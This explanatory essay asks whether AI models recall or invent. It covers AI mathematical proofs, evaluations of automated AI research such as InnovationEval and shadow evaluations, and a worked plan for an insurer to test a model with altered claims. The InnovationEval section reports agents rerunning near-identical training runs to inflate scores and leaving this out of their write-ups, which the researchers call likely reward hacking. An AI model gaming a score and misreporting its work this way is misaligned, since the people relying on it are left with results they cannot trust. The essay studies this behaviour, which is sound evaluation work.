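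A model that only repeated the literature would have answered that Erdős was probably right. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Sawin explains why people had missed the construction. Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The obvious way to extend his idea is to choose another number system and spread the points over a larger and larger area, but this gives essentially the same count of unit distances for every system, so nothing suggests that changing the system helps. The model instead kept the size limit fixed and used an infinite sequence of increasingly complex number systems.

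Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences existed, and Alon and colleagues trace the proof's crucial ideas to several earlier papers. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who commented on the proof, believes that the same group of experts could have found a counterexample in about the same time if asked to look for one. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and suspects that this proof would require fairly few.

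Those are reasonable arguments against calling the proof a deep new theory, but they don't show that the model recalled it. Jacob Tsimerman, another commentator, had looked for a counterexample and thought of using increasingly complex number systems, but he found the idea daunting and made no progress. He warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. Combining known facts into an argument that nobody had made before is genuine reasoning by any useful definition, just as using a known formula on new points is.

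The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 settled a question, open since the late 1970s, about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table fairly quickly. The conjecture was that the permanent of a table with n rows is much harder to calculate, in that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of n.

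Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another later that day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the minimum number of operations as roughly exp((log n)^(4/3)) in Anthropic's proof and exp((log n)^(5/4)) in OpenAI's, leaving out constants. Both minimums eventually exceed any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals exp(k × log n), and log n raised to a power above 1 outgrows any fixed multiple of log n.

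Both proofs compress a calculation and then use diagonalization, a very old technique, so the models again built on what they had learned. But the proofs give different results and differ at key steps, so they are probably not two copies of a forgotten paper. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said that the work went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques (quoted in 张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

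### Credit, capability and the decisions that follow

When someone wrongly announces a correct proof as original, the people who first found it lose credit. If a person leaves out a relevant paper, colleagues usually assume that the person hadn't read it. Wood points out that they can't assume this about a model that is in some sense "familiar" with all the earlier literature. Even in the unit distance proof, which was original, she found that the model had not properly cited closely related work. Another commentator, Victor Wang, asks whether mathematicians who share their papers freely expect AI companies to build headline results on them.

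The dispute sharpened in August 2026, when some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its release of ten results, as Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI's October release came with procedures for revising papers and adding citations, based partly on advice from an independent group of experts, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), found the citations in one of the October papers "often irrelevant and confusing".

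A mistaken claim also distorts estimates of what models can do. Gowers recalls that when he first heard about the unit distance result, he misunderstood and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning he learned that it had found a counterexample, and he was relieved because he thought a model could more plausibly do that without deep insight, though the result was still impressive.

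Selective reporting has a similar effect. Tao warned in January 2026 that successes spread widely while failures usually go unpublished. At the time, a database of attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1–2%. That figure is now too low, since OpenAI's October 2026 results covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had tried, with full solutions to 63% of the 372. Someone who remembers the embarrassment of October 2025 could easily dismiss real discoveries as old solutions.

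Research groups then use these estimates to plan their time. Suppose an expert needs two hours to check each of Aletheia's 212 candidate solutions, or 424 hours in total. That is about 47 hours of checking per new solution if nine are new, but 106 hours, plus the time spent searching the literature, if only four are. A group might reasonably agree to do the checking in the first case and decline in the second.

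The wrong description can also lead people to use a model for the wrong job. The ten references GPT-5 found in October 2025 were a good reason to use it to find forgotten papers, but they were almost no evidence of whether it could prove a theorem that wasn't in any of them.

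## AI research: tests with the original paper withheld

Researchers now test models on AI research much as First Proof tests them on mathematics, by posing a question people have already answered and withholding the paper with the answer.

Several AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, and many people, including some at those companies, think AI systems that improve themselves could be extremely dangerous. A model that can only rebuild published methods is further from being able to improve itself than one that can invent new methods, but the two could produce the same result on a familiar task.

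### Inventing a way to train models

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents the first results of InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers published after the model's training cutoff.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. After a model attempts a question, SDPO gives it feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt, and recalculates the probability of each token in the first attempt given that feedback. Training then moves the model's ordinary probabilities toward the recalculated ones, so the model learns which parts of its attempt to change as well as whether it succeeded. On a set of competitive programming problems, a small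 Qwen model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of the standard method.

Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method without internet access, using up to 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors used for training). The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Some runs in the SDPO paper took about six hours on four GPUs, so each agent's budget would cover roughly 125 runs of that size.

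On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and a slower method can score higher simply because it uses more computing time. Epoch therefore compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task's scope, which reduced the figure to 15%. In the full report of the same title, Owen (2026) gives Fable 5's figure as 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

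If SDPO's gain were the 7.6 points from the programming test, 15% of it would be 1.1 points. Even that gain may not have come from a new idea, since Sol seems to have copied earlier methods.

### How repeated runs inflated the scores

Both agents also reported better results than their methods justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely.

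Suppose that a new method and the old one both average 41%, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs of the new method will then average about 42.5%. Comparing that with a single run of the old method would show a false gain of about 1.5 points, a fifth of the 7.6 points in the programming test. Averaging all ten runs would remove the error, as would running the chosen version again and reporting only the new score.

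The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, but they leave open whether the models cheated deliberately or were confused.

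Both write-ups also gave long explanations of new mechanisms that did little, and barely cited the work they drew on. Missing citations don't make a proof wrong, but a company that believed one of these write-ups could spend a lot of money training a large model with a method that doesn't work.

### Models that already knew the answer

Newer models came out before Epoch finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorized its details. Epoch tested two of these models and also retested Fable 5 with access to the paper's text.

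| Model | Access to SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently using older methods |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | Highest score, from rebuilding part of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried to build SDPO and gave up |
| Claude Fable 5 | Paper supplied | Still fell short of the original SDPO result |

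GPT-6 Astra may be better than Sol at inventing training methods, but its higher score is poor evidence of that. While working, Astra searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", yet it never mentioned SDPO when presenting its method. Epoch attributes most of Astra's score to memorization, a judgment based on the transcripts rather than a measurement. The search supports that judgment, because a model that had never encountered SDPO would have little apparent reason to search for it by name.

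However, recall was not enough to match the human result. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

These results also affect how to read the failures of the models that had not seen the paper. To match SDPO, an agent has to think of a good enough idea and then make it work, so:

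chance of success = chance of having the idea × chance of carrying it out

If an agent can carry out such an idea only one time in five, it will fail 80% of the time even if it always has the idea. So we can't conclude from Sol's failure that it is incapable of inventing something as good as SDPO. An agent might also have the right idea and discard it after a faulty experiment. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method it probably had reason to think would work, and a model that had just thought of the method would have had less reason to persist.

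Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on advanced AI research. These limits may have contributed to both of the model's poor results.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

InnovationEval has a score, so an agent can keep trying things to see what raises it. Many research questions have no such score, and Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on those. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. These researchers wrote out the main question of each paper without hinting at a promising approach. An agent worked on the question and wrote its own paper, which one of the original researchers then reviewed as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call these tests shadow evaluations.

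One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The agent in both cases was Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPUs for experiments and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't online.

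The authors rejected both attempts, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. They complained about poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and dense writing. The persona paper scored highest on originality, with 3 out of 4.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the authors said their own early approaches had been similar. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have recalled the ideas from them, although anyone who knew the field well might have started in the same place. The agents went wrong later. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, mostly using small or artificial tests. With about 110 hours left, it began arguing that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original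 paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

So in these cases the agents failed because they judged their own sensible ideas badly, not because they relied on recalled reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

The agents repaired failing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They did all the engineering except for one software fault that the researchers had to fix. When the researchers surveyed colleagues beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

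Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. When the researchers gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol, it too failed to make a new contribution, and it reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. The same model had inflated its InnovationEval score, and it may have behaved differently there because it had a number to raise.

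### The graders and the number of tests

An author who has spent months on a question may prefer an answer that looks like their own. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two of the project's leaders, acknowledge this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and add that the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They also say they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which the paper describes as doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The main graders were also co-authors of the evaluation.

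The agents' own automated reviewer is a partial check. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But nobody gave it a good paper on the same questions, so it might have rejected any paper. A stronger check would be to give a human team the same six days and have outside experts grade both papers without knowing who wrote which.

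Reviewers at NeurIPS often disagree, too. When the conference sent the same submissions to two committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. This is a serious problem for borderline papers, but less so for papers that confident reviewers scored 1 and 2 out of 6.

The small number of tests is harder to excuse. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an agent using GPT-5 improved on the existing method in only 1 of 15 evaluations. Yet in one run it beat the solution from a spotlight paper at another leading conference. If an agent has a 1 in 15 chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails twice in a row is (14/15)², or 87%. Two rejections are therefore good evidence that an agent is unreliable, but weak evidence that it never succeeds.

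InnovationEval has an even smaller sample, with one human method to match. That method, SDPO, is also an unusually hard target, because most ideas for new training methods never work well enough to publish. A competent human team with the same GPU budget might well have failed to match it.

### Tests that expire

Once a paper is public, later models can train on it, and a test based on it stops measuring invention. The SDPO paper used in InnovationEval appeared in January 2026, and by the time Epoch published its results in October, two new models seemed to have already learned the method in training. The persona paper is now public too, so the question based on it won't be a reliable test of future models.

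New tests are harder to create for AI research than for forecasting, where markets produce new outcomes every day. Each shadow evaluation needs an unpublished paper and authors willing to spend days grading, and each InnovationEval task needs a recent method that clearly beats a known baseline. The tests are therefore likely to stay few, and new and old models will often be compared on different questions, which may not be equally hard.

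An expired task can still show how well a model carries out an idea it already knows, as GPT-6 Astra's attempt did. But new scores on such a task should no longer go on the same chart as scores from models that had to find the idea themselves.

### How estimates of research automation go wrong

Recall can make automated research look closer than it is. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic's Jack Clark cites Claude Mythos Preview's very high score on SWE-bench, calls the benchmark "a reliable proxy" for coding ability, and concludes that AI can now automate "a major component of AI R&D". OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified less than three months earlier, partly because of contamination.

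Clark's conclusion about coding may still be right. He also reports that most people he meets at the leading AI companies now write all their code through AI systems, which is better evidence than the score because it comes from new work. But this doesn't show that the same systems can decide which experiments are worth running. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models, given tasks from Epoch's work, met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

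The opposite mistake is to treat a failed test of originality as a sign that agents contribute little. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to help them. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is the model that achieved 2% of the human gain in InnovationEval. Making a script faster doesn't require a new idea, but researchers spend a lot of time on such work. (The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI at all.)

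Agents can also make progress without help when a computer can score their results. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models in a contest to train a small language model faster. Kirgis and colleagues list an earlier Prime Intellect experiment in which agents beat the company's human baseline on a similar task. Past entries in such contests are public, so agents may have recalled some of the improvements, but a faster training run saves the same amount of money either way.

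How much this speeds up research as a whole depends on the work that agents can't yet do. Kapoor and Narayanan apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If agents do a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do half the work of a project 100 times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast, but if they do 95% of it at that speed, it goes about 17 times as fast. A government or company that mistakes recalled methods for inventions may overestimate the share of the work agents can do and expect a sudden acceleration that doesn't come. If it counts only inventions, it may underestimate that share and have its safeguards ready too late.

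Outsiders have little evidence for estimating p. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, existing benchmarks are insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and most other evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

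## How to test a model before relying on it

An organisation that plans to use a model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can build a test from its own cases. A hospital has patient records, an insurer has claims and a software company has private code, and most of that material has never been online. Such a test shows how the model handles the work the organisation would give it. Building one takes skilled staff time, so the organisation first has to decide which uses need a test.

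### Which uses need the most testing

That depends on how often the cases differ from published examples, what a wrong answer costs, and whether someone can check the answer independently before acting on it. The earlier formula for expected accuracy used f for the share of familiar cases, and a and b for the accuracy on familiar and new ones. If a check catches a share d of the errors, and each error that gets through costs C, then:

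average loss per case = [f(1 − a) + (1 − f)(1 − b)] × (1 − d) × C

With the same accuracies as before (0.95 on familiar cases and 0.60 on unfamiliar ones) and a loss of C = $100 per uncaught error, the average loss per case without a check is $12 when 80% of cases are familiar and $33 when only 20% are. A check that catches 90% of errors cuts the $33 to $3.30. In this example, adding the check reduces the loss more than raising the share of familiar cases from 20% to 80% does, and the check catches errors whether or not they come from recall.

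Average accuracy is misleading if a single error could be disastrous. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted company database as equal failures.

The table ranks five uses, from the one that needs the least testing to the one that needs the most.

| Use | Cases unlike published ones | Cost of a wrong answer | Independent check |
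|---|---|---|---|
| Finding published papers | Few | Low | Open the paper |
| Fixing bugs in private code | Many | Usually moderate | Run the tests, which may miss faults |
| Deciding insurance claims | Some | Moderate to high | Reread the file, which takes time |
| Forecasting inflation or share prices | Many | High | None until the outcome |
| Advising patients at home | Some, often without the patient realising | Possibly fatal | Often none |

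Someone looking for papers can start using the model without testing it first. For patients at home, even a careful test may not be enough, and an organisation could reasonably decide not to use a model at all.

### A test for an insurer

Suppose a travel insurer wants a model to read claims and recommend whether to pay each one in full, pay it in part, reject it, or ask for more information. The model has probably seen many ordinary cancellation claims in training, in which a customer falls ill after buying a policy and the insurer pays.

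The insurer should collect recent unpublished claims, preferably from after the model's training cutoff. A random sample is better than whichever files are easiest to find. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns about exams that ban calculators, because the people who write them choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

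An insurer should adjust the prompt on one set of claims and keep another set only for the final test. Mixing the two is one of the most common and consequential mistakes, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. An insurer that only needs to settle on a prompt could use 50 claims for that and keep 200 for the test.

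An employee writes a version of each of the 200 with one decisive fact changed. In one original, a customer buys a policy on March 1, learns on March 10 that she needs an operation, and cancels her trip. The insurer should pay. In the altered version, she learns about the operation on February 20, and the policy excludes illnesses the customer already knew about, so the insurer should reject the claim. Some alterations should change the correct answer from reject to pay. Otherwise, a model that tends to approve claims would look as if it were recalling the original answers.

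The employee also rewords each original without changing its facts, to see how much rewording alone affects the model's answers. The effect can be large. The Princeton researchers found that AI agents often coped well with technical failures, such as a service that didn't respond, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently.

Two claims specialists then decide every version without seeing the intended answer, and the insurer rewrites or drops any pair on which they disagree. This is necessary because a problem can be ambiguous. In one from Kutakh's experiment, Allan has 40 cannoli at home, buys 60 more, and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The number of cannolis could be 40, 60 or 100. Wrong answer keys also make a model look overconfident when it was right. When the Princeton researchers removed known marking errors from a customer service benchmark,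 almost every agent's confidence predicted its results better.

The model should answer each version several times. A model with a 70% chance of being right on every claim has the same accuracy as one that is always right on 70% of claims and always wrong on the rest. But over five runs, the first gets all five right on only about 17% of claims (0.7⁵), and the second on 70%. The second is much easier to use safely, because staff can find out which claims it gets wrong and handle those themselves. The Princeton group used five runs per task and thinks repeated runs should be a basic requirement. Published scores seldom help with this. Kelly and colleagues knew of no earlier benchmark of basic text and image tasks that measured consistency over both repeated runs and close variants.

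Finally, the employee deletes the decisive facts, in this case both dates, so the right decision is to request more information. (In the medical exams, the researchers removed the correct answer rather than the evidence.) A model that still recommends payment has filled in the usual dates. A model that requests more information for every file would pass this step, so the insurer should mix these files with complete ones.

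Four versions of 200 claims, with five runs each, produce 4,000 answers. A program can mark the decisions, but not the explanations. Agha and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 15 to 20 minutes to score one medical answer in detail, so many researchers use another language model to mark them. Such markers can agree well with experts on overall scores but tend to do worse on subtle points. They can also give higher scores to models from their own family, an effect that moved scores by up to 10 points on one medical benchmark. The insurer should therefore use a marker from a different developer and have its specialists mark a sample too.

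The insurer needs to repeat the test after every model update. The Princeton study covered 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability improved only marginally, and a model could be more accurate than its predecessor but less consistent. Each new test should include some new claims, in case the developer has trained on the old ones.

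| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recent private cases | Weak performance that a public score hid | Reliance on similar published cases |
| One decisive fact changed | Answers that don't follow the facts | Why the model failed, and facts nobody thought to change |
| Same facts, new wording | Dependence on familiar wording | Wrong answers that survive the rewording |
| Expert confirmation | Ambiguous cases and wrong answer keys | Mistakes the experts share |
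| Several runs | Unstable answers | Errors the model makes every time |
| Decisive facts removed | Answers based on assumed facts | Misuse of facts that are present |
| Retest after each update | New weaknesses | Changes the provider doesn't announce |

### Is the drop larger than chance?

Suppose the insurer counts a version as correct if at least three of its five runs were correct, and gets these results:

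| | Altered claim right | Altered claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim right | 142 | 22 |
| Original claim wrong | 6 | 30 |

The model got 164 of the 200 original claims right (82%) and 148 of the 200 altered ones (74%), a drop of 8 points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, shows whether chance could easily have produced the drop.

The test uses only the 28 pairs in which the two results differ. The 142 pairs the model got right both times add equally to both scores, and the 30 it got wrong both times add nothing to either. The whole drop, (22 − 6) ÷ 200 = 8%, comes from the 28 pairs that differ.

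If altering a claim made no difference to the model's chance of success, each of those 28 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The insurer would expect about 14 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √28 ÷ 2 = 2.65. The actual 22 is 8 above 14, or 3.02 standard deviations. McNemar's formula gives the square of that number:

(22 − 6)² ÷ (22 + 6) = 256 ÷ 28 ≈ 9.1

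The p-value is about 0.003, so a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in a thousand if the alterations had no effect. (An exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.004.) An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 82% with 74% as if they came from unrelated sets of claims would get a p-value of about 0.05 and might dismiss a real problem.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 13 points, so the insurer knows that there is a drop but not whether it is a minor problem or a severe one.

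The pairs also have to be independent. Five runs of one pair don't count as five pairs, and neither do five slightly different alterations of the same claim. In Kutakh's results, when the model wrote a program to solve each problem, it got only the original form right in 31 pairs and only the changed form right in 14, which gives 17² ÷ 45 = 6.4 and a p-value of about 0.01. But the 1,000 pairs included many versions of the same problems, and up to nine of the 31 came from a single problem about Allan's cannoli. Without those nine, the split is 22 to 14 and the p-value is about 0.18, which leaves little evidence of a drop.

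Even a very small p-value shows only that the altered claims were harder for this model, which could have causes other than recall. If an exclusion takes more careful reading than an ordinary payment, the specialists should also be slower or less accurate on the altered claims. If the rewriting was clumsy, the model's accuracy should also fall on the reworded originals.

The wrong answers are better evidence. Each altered claim has three possible wrong decisions, one of which was right for the original claim. If the model chose among the three at random, it would repeat the original decision in about 7 of the 22 failures. If it repeated that decision in 20 of them, and its explanations left out the changed date, the most likely cause would be recall of the usual case. A test with only two possible decisions can't show this, because every wrong answer is then the original answer.

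A non-significant result doesn't prove that the model is safe either. For example, a split of 14 to 6 is a drop of 4 points, with a p-value of about 0.07. If the model's true rates were 7% of pairs in one direction and 3% in the other, the insurer would need roughly 490 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

### Safeguards during use

Testing estimates how often a model will be wrong, but the insurer also needs ways to catch errors once the model is in use. Calculators and code execution are the easiest to add, and they help a lot when the difficulty is arithmetic. In one experiment that Kutakh summarises, replacing the numbers in school problems with much larger ones reduced accuracy by about 70% when models worked in words and by only 14.3% when they wrote programs.

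Writing programs helps much less when the difficulty is understanding the question. In another study Kutakh cites, changing the numbers lowered the performance of program-writing models by 11.8%, compared with 14.0% for models working in words. Adding unnecessary information lowered it by 40.6–43.9% for the program-writing models and 31.8–39.4% for the others. In Kutakh's own experiment, writing programs did not reduce the drop on changed problems.

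In one of Kutakh's problems, Mike writes to three pen pals. Each gets two five-page letters a week, and a page takes him six minutes, so he spends 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or three hours, a week. A version of the model that wrote and ran its code one step at a time answered six hours on all eight attempts. Kutakh thinks it also counted the letters Mike received. The computer did the arithmetic correctly, but the set-up was wrong, and running the code again could not fix that. Similarly, a program that counts days would help the insurer if the model often miscounted them, but not if the model ignored the date of the diagnosis.

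Proof checkers are stricter, since they reject any step that doesn't follow, but they don't check whether the model has proved the right statement. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to Erdős problems failed in this way. A company's software tests have the same limit, because they check only what somebody thought to test.

In the experiment on how explanations affect reliance, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. But a source about the usual case will support the usual answer even when the case at hand is different, as with the ants puzzle. The insurer would do better to require an exact quotation from the customer's file for each fact that decides the claim. A program can confirm that the quotation is in the file, and an employee can see at once if the date is missing.

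Abstention, or letting the model decline to answer, helps only if the model declines cases it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose it is right on 80% of claims and declines a fifth of them. If it declines claims at random, it is still right on 80% of the rest, and staff have extra work with no gain in accuracy. It would be right on all the rest if it declined exactly the claims it would have got wrong. The Princeton group found that most agents couldn't distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail, which suggests that many would be closer to declining at random. The stricter prompt in the Phantom Recall study also allowed abstention, but it changed too many other things to show whether abstention helped. The insurer can measure the benefit by requiring an answer to every test claim and comparing accuracy on the claims the model would have declined with accuracy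 on the rest.

Human review, the usual last resort, may be less reliable than organisations tend to assume. In the randomised trial that Agha and colleagues describe, physicians gained nothing from access to a model that outperformed them. That trial measured whether people accept good advice, so the insurer should separately test whether its reviewers catch bad advice. With the reviewers' general agreement, it could add 50 wrong recommendations to their normal work and correct any they miss before a customer is affected. If staff catch 30, they miss 40% of errors. On claims like the altered ones, where the model is wrong 26% of the time, about 10% of decisions would still be wrong after review (0.26 × 0.4). That may be acceptable for small claims but not for a medical evacuation.

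### What published guidance asks for

Most published benchmarks would fall short of this procedure. A team led by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute (Bean and colleagues) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing models, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the ability it claims to measure. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

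(The reviewers did not always agree with each other. On a sample of papers that two people read, their agreement score averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences.)

The team's recommendations come close to addressing recall, but its checklist doesn't require a version of each question with a decisive fact changed. The team suggests that benchmark designers state what doesn't count as the ability being tested, for example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". It also asks them to test for contamination, keep some questions private, and find out whether the source material is common in training data. The team recognises that a model can benefit from remembering part of an answer or something closely related.

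Steunebrink (2026) reports in *How to Create a Benchmark* that contamination and missing statistical tests are still common in widely used benchmarks for AI agents.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists organisations that deploy AI among the intended readers, along with developers and outside testers. According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft warns that internet access during a test can introduce contamination.

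The Princeton comment on this draft recommends that NIST add tests with repeated runs, reworded prompts and changed data formats, none of which should change the correct answer. A model that approves every cancellation claim regardless of the diagnosis date could pass all three tests.

Two other NIST publications may help an organisation design its own test. AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, and illustrates the difference with 22 models and three benchmarks. For the insurer, a score of 82% on 200 original claims implies an accuracy of about 77% to 87% on all claims of the same kind. The range does not apply to new kinds of claim. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method for building a custom assessment.

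A third NIST programme addresses contamination by testing models on data their developers never receive. An organisation can submit an original dataset and a task, and receive measurements of how leading models perform (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks all involve analysing images, so the programme is not yet much help with insurance claims.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, finished its guidance in July 2026. It advises evaluators to consider contamination when choosing a benchmark, and to reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private. It also recommends running several trials per question, calculating how many questions the test needs, and reporting a margin of error with every result.

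The network's guidance, though, does not cover recall. It contains no test of whether an answer changes when the relevant facts change, and no method for telling a remembered answer from a reasoned one. It also excludes how to build a new test and how to interpret the results, which are what the insurer most needs. Keeping questions private prevents a model from memorising them, but a private claim can still closely resemble thousands of published ones.

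The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is for companies that develop models, not companies that buy them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is optional because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026.

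According to the network's guidance, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in the method. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Recall threatens both, because a memorised question can inflate the score, which then doesn't carry over to new cases. An evaluator could therefore use altered cases as evidence of validity under the code.

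According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the same appendix requires developers to use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. Developers might, for example, give the model more computing time, better tools or further training. This is sensible when they are testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm. But the insurer loses money if it overestimates the model, and a developer could fully meet this requirement without checking whether the model noticed the date.
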